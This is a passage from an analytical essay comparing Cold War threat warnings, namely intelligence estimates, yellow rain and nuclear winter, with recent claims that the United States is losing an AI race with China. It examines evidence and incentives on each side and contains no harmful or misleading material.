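In the United States, hardly anyone stood to gain from raising the alarm. No armed service operated biological weapons after Nixon's decision, so none had a force to enlarge in response, and supporters of arms control had a treaty to protect. This fits Friedman's view that new dangers lack promoters. Even a promoter would have had little to show the public, because a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory from above.

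### Secrecy, incentives and bad assumptions

Secrecy can make an estimate too high or too low. It led American analysts to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles in 1960 and, in 1949, to think the first Soviet bomb was further off than it was. Incentives should bias estimates more predictably, towards whatever benefits the estimator. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether an estimate changes when better evidence arrives. When satellites disproved the missile gap, only the air force held out for a higher number. Secrecy had misled the other agencies, but the air force probably had another reason for its estimate.

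The mid-1960s forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers fit neither explanation well. The agencies had good photographs, and even the air force's forecasts were too low. The agencies had settled on a theory of what Soviet leaders wanted and kept it for several years while the Soviet Union built many more launchers.

A February 1976 CIA review of the agency's own estimates, included in the documents Garthoff selected, found that analysts had underestimated the size of the Soviet ICBM build-up but overestimated Soviet missile defences. They had also expected Soviet weapons that could destroy American missile silos to achieve high accuracy sooner than they did, but had underestimated how many warheads the missiles would carry and how much weight they could lift.

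A more systematic review in April 1989 found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their intercontinental forces. In 1975, for example, the agencies predicted that the Soviets would replace more than 90 per cent of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 per cent. The agencies also predicted when 17 weapon systems would enter service after 1970. Their dates were too early for 10, accurate for 6 and too late for 1.

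In the mid-1970s the agencies forecast the number of Soviet warheads accurately, but only because two errors cancelled out. They expected new missiles to arrive faster than they did, and submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they did.

The review also found that analysts had used the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment, but the Soviets never built at that rate again. As a result, the agencies went from underestimating deployment in one decade to overestimating it in the next. Wohlstetter had noticed the same swing earlier. In his account, the missile gap was partly a reaction to the discovery in 1957 that the agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBM test to come later than it did.

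People both overestimated and underestimated Cold War dangers, so a new warning's resemblance to the missile gap is only weak evidence against it. Suppose the warning depends on secret information and comes from people whose budgets would grow if others believed it. If, to use invented figures, 80 per cent of false warnings and 60 per cent of true ones have those features, a reader who started at even odds should now put the chance of a false alarm at 57 per cent. To find the real proportions, researchers would have to collect warnings before anyone knew whether they were true.

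## Yellow rain and nuclear winter: two alarms tested by outside scientists

In the early 1980s, outside scientists could examine the evidence for two alarms, whereas hardly anyone outside government had been able to check the evidence for the missile gap or Team B's claims about Soviet weapons. American officials accused the Soviet Union of helping its allies to poison villagers in Southeast Asia, and their evidence included spotted leaves that any botanist could examine under a microscope. Soon afterwards, a group of scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the continents below freezing, and other researchers with a climate model could repeat the calculation.

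### Poison from the sky

On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare. Samples from Southeast Asia contained high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds. Tucker (2001) explains in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* that such attacks would have been the first military use of toxins and a Soviet breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

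The reports came mainly from the Hmong, a highland people in Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists. After the Americans left in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese forces attacked Hmong villages, and tens of thousands of people fled to Thailand. Many refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs. They said vomiting, bleeding, blisters and death followed. By the end of 1981 the American count for Laos was 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths. Resistance forces in Cambodia reported another 124 attacks. The Carter administration had protested to Moscow about the suspected attacks before Ronald Reagan took office.

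No known chemical weapon caused all these symptoms. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in army medical intelligence, noticed that they resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of toxins from moulds that grow on grain. The government sent leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia to Chester Mirocha at the University of Minnesota, who reported finding three trichothecenes. Joseph Rosen of Rutgers University found three in a yellow powder that ABC News had brought back from a refugee camp. In February 1982 the intelligence agencies admitted that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

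### Pollen and bees

The month before, a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, had looked at a sample under a microscope and seen that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples of the yellow material, and *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that every one was mainly pollen.

In November 1982, American officials disclosed that yellow rain contained pollen and said it was part of the weapon. Watson suggested that the toxins entered the skin while the liquid was wet, and that people then breathed in the dried pollen, which was the right size to lodge in their lungs. She called it a "very clever, clever mixture". But the dried spots showed no tendency to turn into dust that could be inhaled.

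Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, read the transcripts of these briefings and began collecting samples. He took some to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian. She found pollen from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A liquid from one spray tank should have left much the same mixture in every spot. In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague brought together 35 government and university experts to discuss the findings. At the end of the meeting a botanist suggested calling Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand. After hearing the spots described, Seeley said they were bee droppings.

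The pollen grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, points out that for the official theory to hold, the Soviet Union would have had to import tons of digested pollen from Southeast Asia and then send it back as a weapon.

Asian honeybees were not known to defecate in large groups, so it was still unclear whether they could produce anything resembling rain. In March 1984 Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand with a Thai bee expert to find out. They saw a swarm, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Another shower fell on the men. A newspaper report from that April, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, says it left about 200 spots per square metre on their clothes and Land Rover. It also quotes an unnamed State Department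 official admitting that bees might account for some of the samples.

In 1976 villagers in China's Jiangsu province found yellow spots after showers and called them "yellow rain". Some blamed poison from aircraft. Researchers from Nanjing University identified the spots as bee droppings and published their results in 1977, four years before Haig's speech, but Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983.

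### The missing toxins

Bees explained the spots but not the toxins that Mirocha and Rosen had reported, so other laboratories looked for the toxins. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood, urine or tissue. Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none.

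The most telling comparison involved a single sample, supposedly sprayed from a plane near Phu Bia mountain in Laos in March 1981. Mirocha's laboratory reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, its highest result for any alleged attack. The army and Porton Down found none in their portions, though their tests could detect as little as a few parts per million.

Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the second round of tests. An American naval scientist did find that trichothecenes can disappear from the surface of a leaf within a week. But the government had sent the Phu Bia sample to Minnesota seven months after the alleged attack, and if the toxin breaks down that quickly, it is hard to see how so much had survived. The blood tests have a similar problem. When army researchers injected monkeys with T-2, its main breakdown product was a useful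 sign of poisoning for only about six hours, but most Hmong refugees gave blood weeks after leaving the places where they said they had been attacked.

Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination in Mirocha's laboratory. His group had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years, and traces left on glassware can produce a false positive when chemists test for parts per billion. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Meselson had at first suggested that villagers had eaten mouldy grain, which would mean that the toxins were present, but he and his colleagues later argued that the detections were probably mistakes. It is reasonable for critics to offer more than one explanation, and neither of these involves a weapon. Still, the finding that the yellow spots were bee droppings is much better established than either explanation of the toxin results.

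### Asking the witnesses again

The early interviews had been badly designed. Interpreters picked only refugees who said they had seen a chemical attack. The first question on the army's questionnaire was about their health before "this incident", which presupposed that there had been one. Tucker adds that many refugees saw cooperation as a way to win asylum in the West, and that former resistance officers ran the camps.

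From November 1983, a joint State and Defense Department team spent three years in Thailand checking these accounts. One man who had said he saw attacks now said he had heard about them from others. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, told the team he had never seen any sign of one. Doctors examined people who said they had been gassed and usually found the effects of smoke, explosions or exhaustion. In November 1985, the team cabled Washington that the information about the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion.

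The government did not publish this finding. Meselson and his colleagues obtained the cables through the Freedom of Information Act. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) recounts that the administration meanwhile kept repeating the charge in its yearly reports on Soviet treaty violations, from 1984 to at least 1987. By Kaufmann's test of a double standard, this is the worst part of the affair. An official could reasonably have asked for an investigation in 1981, when the charge was a hypothesis with some support, but by late 1985 officials had the results of one and kept quiet about them.

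### The case for the defence

Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer give the fullest defence in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007). Katz was then a consultant to the State Department's biological weapons office. The two went through 8,529 pages of declassified files and interviewed 48 experts, 20 of whom had taken part in investigations.

They argue that bees can't account for the 69 attacks reported in Afghanistan, where showers of bee droppings are not known to happen, or for the quarter of all reported attacks that involved no aircraft. Some samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen. Between 1979 and 1982, more than 60 per cent of refugee reports matched other intelligence about battles and flights. Symptoms were similar in three countries, and no local disease seemed to explain them.

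Katz and Singer divided the evidence into twelve blocks, scored ten of them for reliability and for how strongly they supported each of three explanations, and compared the averages. Deliberate attack averaged 7.64 out of 10, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They had tested the method on Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*, and had correctly identified the culprit with it. They concluded that someone had used chemical or toxin weapons, though they could not identify the agent, the purpose or the party responsible.

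Their objections to the bee theory are fair, but the scoring is less convincing. Its largest flaw is that it treats natural causes and fabrication as competing explanations, when the critics' account combines bee droppings with war wounds, disease, tear gas, rumour and laboratory error. An explanation made of several ordinary causes will look weak if each has to explain everything alone. The match with known battles also does little to show which theory is right, because people near a battle are more likely to be hurt, breathe smoke and see aircraft whether or not anyone drops poison. Nobody recovered a confirmed chemical shell or rocket after hundreds of alleged attacks.

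The two sides disagree about who tested positive. Katz and Singer say that laboratories found toxins in samples from 26 of 146 alleged victims and in none from the controls, who had not been exposed and were tested for comparison. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military intelligence report in which 24 of 146 *controls* tested positive. If both figures were right, 18 per cent of alleged victims and 16 per cent of controls had the toxins, and the blood tests would be no evidence of an attack. But both sides give a total of 146, which suggests that one of them may have mislabelled a single group of people. The samples no longer exist, so only an audit of the original paperwork could settle the disagreement.

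Douglas Feith, who served in the Reagan administration, argued that the evidence might not be enough to convict, but that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. That is a good reason to raise an alarm early and in tentative language. Haig made the accusation without that caution, which left his successors with a firm claim to defend.

The US government had still not withdrawn the yellow rain accusation when Meselson and Robinson wrote about it in 2008, although Robert Gates had told the Senate in 1991 that the CIA's claim about chemical warfare in Afghanistan was false. In 1994 three US army scientists called the investigation "a prime example of how not to conduct" one. No evidence has emerged that the secret Soviet biological weapons programme made trichothecenes.

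Friedman expects the expense and effort of checking a claim to keep critics away, but here a few academics could do it with microscopes and plane tickets. They also had an incentive, because a scientist earns a reputation by showing that a government is wrong. Meselson had leaves from Laos within about a year of Haig's speech. He could not visit Sverdlovsk until 1992, and had at first thought Moscow's account of events there might be right. After he gained access, he led an investigation that traced the anthrax to the military laboratory.

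### From burning cities to cold fields

In the nuclear winter debate, the roles were reversed, with scientists raising the alarm and officials among the doubters. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would set cities, forests and oil stores on fire, and that earlier studies had neglected the smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated how the smoke would affect the climate in a December 1983 *Science* paper known as TTAPS, after their initials.

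In their account, heat from the explosions ignites buildings and fuel over a wide area. If enough fires burn close together, they may merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that rises above the weather, into the stratosphere, can stay there for years. Soot absorbs sunlight very well, so less sunlight reaches the ground, which continues to lose heat to space. Land cools within days, while the oceans cool slowly because they store far more heat.

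For wars of several thousand megatons, TTAPS found that daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could drop to between -15 and -25°C. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.) The paper's most surprising result was that a much smaller war, with a hundred megatons exploded over city centres, could keep land below freezing for months, even in summer.

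The smaller war came out nearly as badly for two reasons. The amount of soot depends mainly on what burns, so a small bomb on a city can produce more than a large one on a missile silo. Each additional layer of smoke also has less light left to block. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ), where τ is the smoke's optical depth, a measure of its thickness. At an optical depth of 2, about the level TTAPS gave for the hundred-megaton war, 14 per cent gets through. Doubling the smoke cuts that to 2 per cent, so the first half blocks most of the sunlight.

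In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could cause the climatic catastrophe. He urged the superpowers, which had tens of thousands of warheads, to cut their arsenals below that threshold.

The calculation was crude, as its authors acknowledged. They modelled a single column of air above land, with smoke spread evenly around it. Their model had no winds to clear the smoke from some places and no oceans to warm the coasts. The paper noted that real oceans would reduce the cooling, but readers of the abstract could easily miss that.

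### The magazine first

Most Americans heard about nuclear winter from *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers and reached millions of homes. Sagan's article appeared there on 30 October 1983, and a public conference opened in Washington the next day. *Science* published the paper almost eight weeks later.

Sagan's group had shown the work to many other scientists at a closed meeting in the spring, so it had received some review. But most experts whom reporters called in November could not yet read the technical paper. Sagan thought the danger was urgent and the public had a right to know. He was a well-known opponent of the arms race, and the early publicity made it easier for critics to treat the science as part of his politics. It also led people to picture frozen continents before anyone had tried a better model, so a later, smaller estimate was bound to look like a retreat.

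Haig had also gone public before other laboratories could check his evidence. But TTAPS printed its assumptions and methods, so opponents could find the weak points without a Freedom of Information request.

### Nuclear autumn

Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model that included winds, oceans and seasons. "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", their article in the summer 1986 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, reported much milder results. In the model, a large war in July cooled land in the northern middle latitudes by about 12°C on average, roughly a third of the drop in TTAPS, and the worst was over in weeks. A winter war caused even less cooling. They wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions could now be "relegated to a vanishingly low level of probability", and they found no good basis for Sagan's threshold.

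Thompson and Schneider still thought the danger was real. A summer 12 degrees colder than usual would ruin harvests, and people far from the war could starve. But the name that stuck, "nuclear autumn", made the danger sound easy to survive. The correction had come from within climate science, less than three years after the *Parade* article. Schneider was known for warning about global warming, so it is hard to attribute his result to support for nuclear weapons.

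In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan warned on television that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but very little reached the stratosphere, and it did not disrupt Asian harvests. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

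The Kuwait oil fires tested one step in the theory, the height that smoke reaches, but not the whole theory, because hundreds of separate wellheads do not burn like a city. Another natural experiment gave the opposite result in 2017, when satellites followed smoke from Canadian forest fires high into the stratosphere. Soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, an effect called self-lofting. In the personal newsletter *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff lists the satellite study among the reasons to take nuclear winter seriously again.

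### The cold comes back

By then newer models had revived the alarm. In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. They assumed the fires would put five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and in the simulation the world cooled by more than 1°C on average. With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, average cooling reached 7 or 8°C. These averages include the oceans, so the middle of a continent would cool far more. The 1980s models had mostly covered only weeks or months and had left out much of the stratosphere, whereas in the newer ones the smoke stayed aloft for years.

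In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated the large war in two modern climate models and found summer temperatures below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after such a war, assuming that international food trade stopped.

All these results depend on the soot figure, which is also their weakest part. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the fires themselves in the India-Pakistan case and found that far less soot reached the stratosphere, too little to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn. A weapons laboratory has an obvious interest in a mild answer, and researchers who have warned of nuclear winter for decades have an interest in a severe one, but knowing this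 doesn't help determine how much of a modern city would burn.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee confirmed that it is physically possible for fires from a nuclear war to cool the climate, but did not estimate by how much. It did no modelling of its own, but set out four wars for others to simulate, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions. It criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads when today's stockpiles are much smaller. Some studies also assumed that both sides would fire their entire arsenals, while the committee thought about half was more likely.

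The committee found that uncertainty grows at each step, and that the fires and their smoke are among the least understood parts. If the amount of fuel in a city, the soot from each tonne burned and the share of soot reaching the stratosphere could each be half or twice the best guess, the total soot reaching the stratosphere could be anywhere from one-eighth to eight times the central estimate. Kaufmann's test about worst-case assertions is meant to catch researchers who use the high figure for all three, though using all the low figures would be the opposite mistake.

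The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, paid for the study. The trade publication Exchange Monitor, in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, emphasised the study's advice to concentrate less on extreme cases. That is a fair reading, but the committee did not say the extreme cases were wrong. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), written for the Arms Control Association, describes scientists as still divided.

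Public warnings do not reflect this uncertainty. A month before the review came out, Lynas (2025) wrote in *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that nuclear winter "would destroy civilization beyond repair within months or years". Some models support a catastrophe on that scale, but none can show that recovery would be impossible, and the sentence gives no probabilities.

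The accepted view has therefore moved from severe cooling to mild and back towards severe, and after more than forty years it is still not settled. Cuts in nuclear arsenals have also changed the question. The Future of Life Institute's *X-risk news of the week* credits fear of nuclear winter with helping to bring about those cuts. The institute campaigns on such dangers, so it has an interest in believing that warnings work, and the effect of that fear is hard to separate from the effect of the Cold War's end. But if the institute is even partly right, the 1983 alarm contributed to cuts that made its largest scenarios out of date.

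### A comparison with artificial intelligence

In February 2024 the security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack used this history to criticise how people talk about AI. Their essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Today's AI Threat*, responds to a 2023 statement in which AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think the comparison with nuclear war encourages all-or-nothing thinking. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, as a disturbance that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. Their examples are disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media that weaken a shared sense of reality.

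The comparison between nuclear winter and AI-made propaganda is strongest on uncertainty. Like an estimate of nuclear winter's effects, an estimate of how much AI-made propaganda would damage a democracy depends on a chain of uncertain steps: how many people see it, how many believe it, and what they do as a result. Both dangers could also reach countries that had no part in creating them.

The comparison with nuclear winter works badly for timing. Nuclear winter would follow a definite event, and temperatures would fall within days or weeks. The harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe are gradual and, in their view, have already begun, which makes them more like air pollution. Researchers can therefore measure whether false stories change opinions this year, but they cannot run an experiment on the smoke from a hundred burning cities. However, the physics of smoke and sunlight is well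 understood, and no comparable equations exist for public trust.

Comparing AI to nuclear winter is no more moderate than comparing it to nuclear war. In the famine studies, nuclear winter kills far more people than the bombs do, so someone who fears extinction from AI could accept the analogy without changing their view. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack object to picturing the danger as a single sudden catastrophe, but a warning about AI can be inflated or sound whether or not it uses that picture.

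## Claims that the United States is losing an AI race with China

The claim that the United States is losing a technological race with China is the AI warning closest in form to the missile gap. It concerns a secretive rival and a technology with military uses, and some of the people who repeat it would profit from a larger American effort. But much better evidence is available than in 1957, because Chinese companies publish many of their best AI models and outsiders can test them.

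People who say that America is losing may mean that China is already ahead or soon will be. Others say that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system will gain decisive power over everyone else. This second claim can justify a race even if America is well ahead, so measuring who is ahead can't refute it.

### From "already over" to "whoever wins"

In October 2021, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, made one of the boldest claims when he told the *Financial Times* that the contest with China was "already over". He partly blamed long American debates about the ethics of AI. Earlier that year, a commission set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States in AI within ten years, but did not say that this had happened.

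In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series Situational Awareness that whoever led in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the superintelligence he expected to follow it, would gain decisive power. AGI would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

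On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. DeepSeek had said that the main training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost under $6 million. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, replied that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and had cost less to train largely because training costs were falling everywhere. He still wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, because he thought a temporary American lead might become a lasting one.

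When heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his replies from the *New York Times*: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Chaillan, by contrast, had wanted the United States to move faster because he thought it was behind.

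### How a lead might become decisive

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent systems could do the work of billions of scientists and so compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition, which he credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. In his view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He thinks the leader could even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones.

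He expected Western companies to lead by default and did not say that China was ahead, but he saw a way for China to catch up. It could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than America and steal the key methods from poorly guarded American laboratories.

Each of these steps is plausible, but the essay is weakest on whether China would try. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Communist Party's intentions, yet he wants the United States to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He gives no probability for such an effort, so this is worst-case reasoning. A military planner might defend it as prudent if preparing for the worst did little harm, but a race could itself be dangerous.

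The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others say that spies would soon erase any lead. Aschenbrenner agrees that spying is a danger and calls for much better security. Nobody can test the claim about decisive power until someone builds a superintelligence.

He also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let a country pause for six months to check that its systems were under control. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if the leading country would spend the time on safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would.

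### Two races against nobody

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge University, argued in 2022 that brilliant and well-meaning people had twice joined an imaginary race. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, so the physicists who urged Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb had reason to fear that Hitler would get one first. But in June 1942 the Nazi leadership decided against a large bomb programme. Germany's armaments minister and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials elsewhere. The Manhattan Project continued, and at its peak it cost 0.4 per cent of American national output.

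Belfield's other case is the missile gap. He repeats Daniel Ellsberg's doubtful figure of four Soviet missiles, but his argument depends only on the Soviet force being small, which it was.

In his view, both efforts mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade for the atomic bomb and five years for intercontinental missiles. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin died in 1953, the major powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. These estimates are guesses, and five years looks high for the missiles, since the United States was already developing the Atlas before Sputnik.

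Ellsberg's description of working at RAND also struck Belfield. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, reading secret studies late into the night. He and a colleague did not join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect from it. They believed they knew more about the coming danger than generals or the president, and Ellsberg said he would gladly have worked without pay. Belfield had heard people who work on AI risk say the same about pensions and pay, and he recognised the blunt arguments, the long hours and the feeling of belonging to a small group trying to save the world.

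Such a group, he feared, might one day persuade itself that a rival had more than a one-in-ten chance of building AGI first. Its members would then call for a crash programme, despite having warned for years against racing. At the Manhattan Project's share of national output, it would have cost about $84 billion a year. Belfield drew three lessons:

- Make sure there is a race before joining it. Researchers who stop publishing, large computing sites and government budgets can all give clues about what a rival is doing.
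- Be wary of secrecy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme, but officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why.
- Scientists should not give up their power easily, because a crash programme needs experts to argue for it and then to do the work.

A reader replied that other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information that led Rotblat to leave, but they stayed. Learning the truth about a rival may therefore not be enough to make people stop once they have given years to a project. Belfield agreed and added that the United States did not slow its missile programme when the gap disappeared.

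Belfield qualifies his argument by saying that the physicists were arguably right to act on what they knew at the time, so their fear does not count as inflated under the definition used here. He also mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American forecast that the first Soviet bomb would come later than it did.

In July 2022 Belfield and Christian Ruhl made the argument to policy makers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They thought warnings of an "AI gap" overstated China's position, since America and its allies dominated advanced chips and the most influential research, and more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there. They still accepted that China is a real threat and that some crash programmes are justified. One reader objected that students who stay can also spy, which is close to Aschenbrenner's later worry. The article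 also relied on a warning from the engineer Missy Cummings that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so lure its rivals into chasing abilities that nobody has.

### About four to seven months

Faking progress became harder once Chinese companies began publishing the weights of strong models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they make up most of the model. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and give it new tests without the company's permission. The strongest American models are closed, so customers use them through the company's computers without getting a copy.

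The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best model overall was not significantly better. By this measure, open models lagged by an average of four months.

That method counts close results in the open model's favour. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag became six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The best score had been about 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and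 raised it to over 153. By the stricter rule, Kimi was five months behind when it came out.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that on 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders.

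| Measured by | Ability | Models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
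| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the row doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April.

The size of the measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of tests. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The newsletter Interconnects says that the US government's testing centre uses some private tests, which can make the gap look larger. It adds that both the centre and Epoch run coding tests in simple set-ups that lack the tools models learn to use in training.

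Even so, none of these measurements puts a published Chinese model ahead of the best American ones, and they don't support Chaillan's claim that the contest was already over in 2021. The claim that China is close behind is true, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 was a fair reason to stop assuming that China was years behind. The claim that China will soon be ahead is less certain. On Epoch's general index, China has kept pace since 2023 but has not narrowed its four-month lag. Some Chinese companies may also be training their models on the output of American ones, which would help them follow closely but would not by itself put them ahead.

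### What published weights cannot show

Testers can check an AI model's abilities once they download it. Britain's government and a private research group can test the same model, and people who distrust both can repeat the tests. Outsiders could start checking DeepSeek's R1 on the day it was released, whereas the claim of a missile gap with the Soviet Union lasted almost four years and took satellites to disprove.

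Chinese companies may have better models than those they have published, and some already sell strong models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, without publishing the weights. American companies also hold back models, for safety or commercial reasons, so Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the American lead. The gap between the best unreleased models on each side could be larger or smaller than the gap between the published ones.

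This uncertainty is not evidence of a secret Chinese lead. Team B made the mistake of treating similar uncertainty as evidence of a Soviet submarine detector that nobody could find. A secret project large enough to overtake the American companies would need many chips, many skilled people and a lot of electricity, all of which intelligence agencies can look for. Outsiders would lose their best evidence if Chinese companies stopped publishing model weights, which they are free to do at any time. But publishing weights is also dangerous, because users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

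### Does China's government want AGI?

Published weights are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they report that Chinese leaders do not talk or act in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who writes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

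That goes a little too far. In 2017 China's government announced a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI. But leading an industry is different from seeking a decisive weapon, and a company's goal is not necessarily its government's. Chinese companies have also published their models' weights, which is some evidence that the government does not expect these models to decide the balance of power. If it did, it would probably not let companies give them to its rival, although it might do so while keeping something better.

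The evidence also consists mostly of public statements and behaviour, which a government can manage. Rendall and colleagues are advocates too, since they want both countries to avoid a race. They point out that American policy has been inconsistent with a race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

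Chinese leaders may change their minds if they hear often enough that America intends to dominate them. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which Belfield counts as another mistaken race, grew partly from a false belief about the Americans.

### Who gains

Fear of China most obviously benefits American AI companies, because it helps them argue for government contracts, quicker permits for data centres and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in AI in the year he published his essay.

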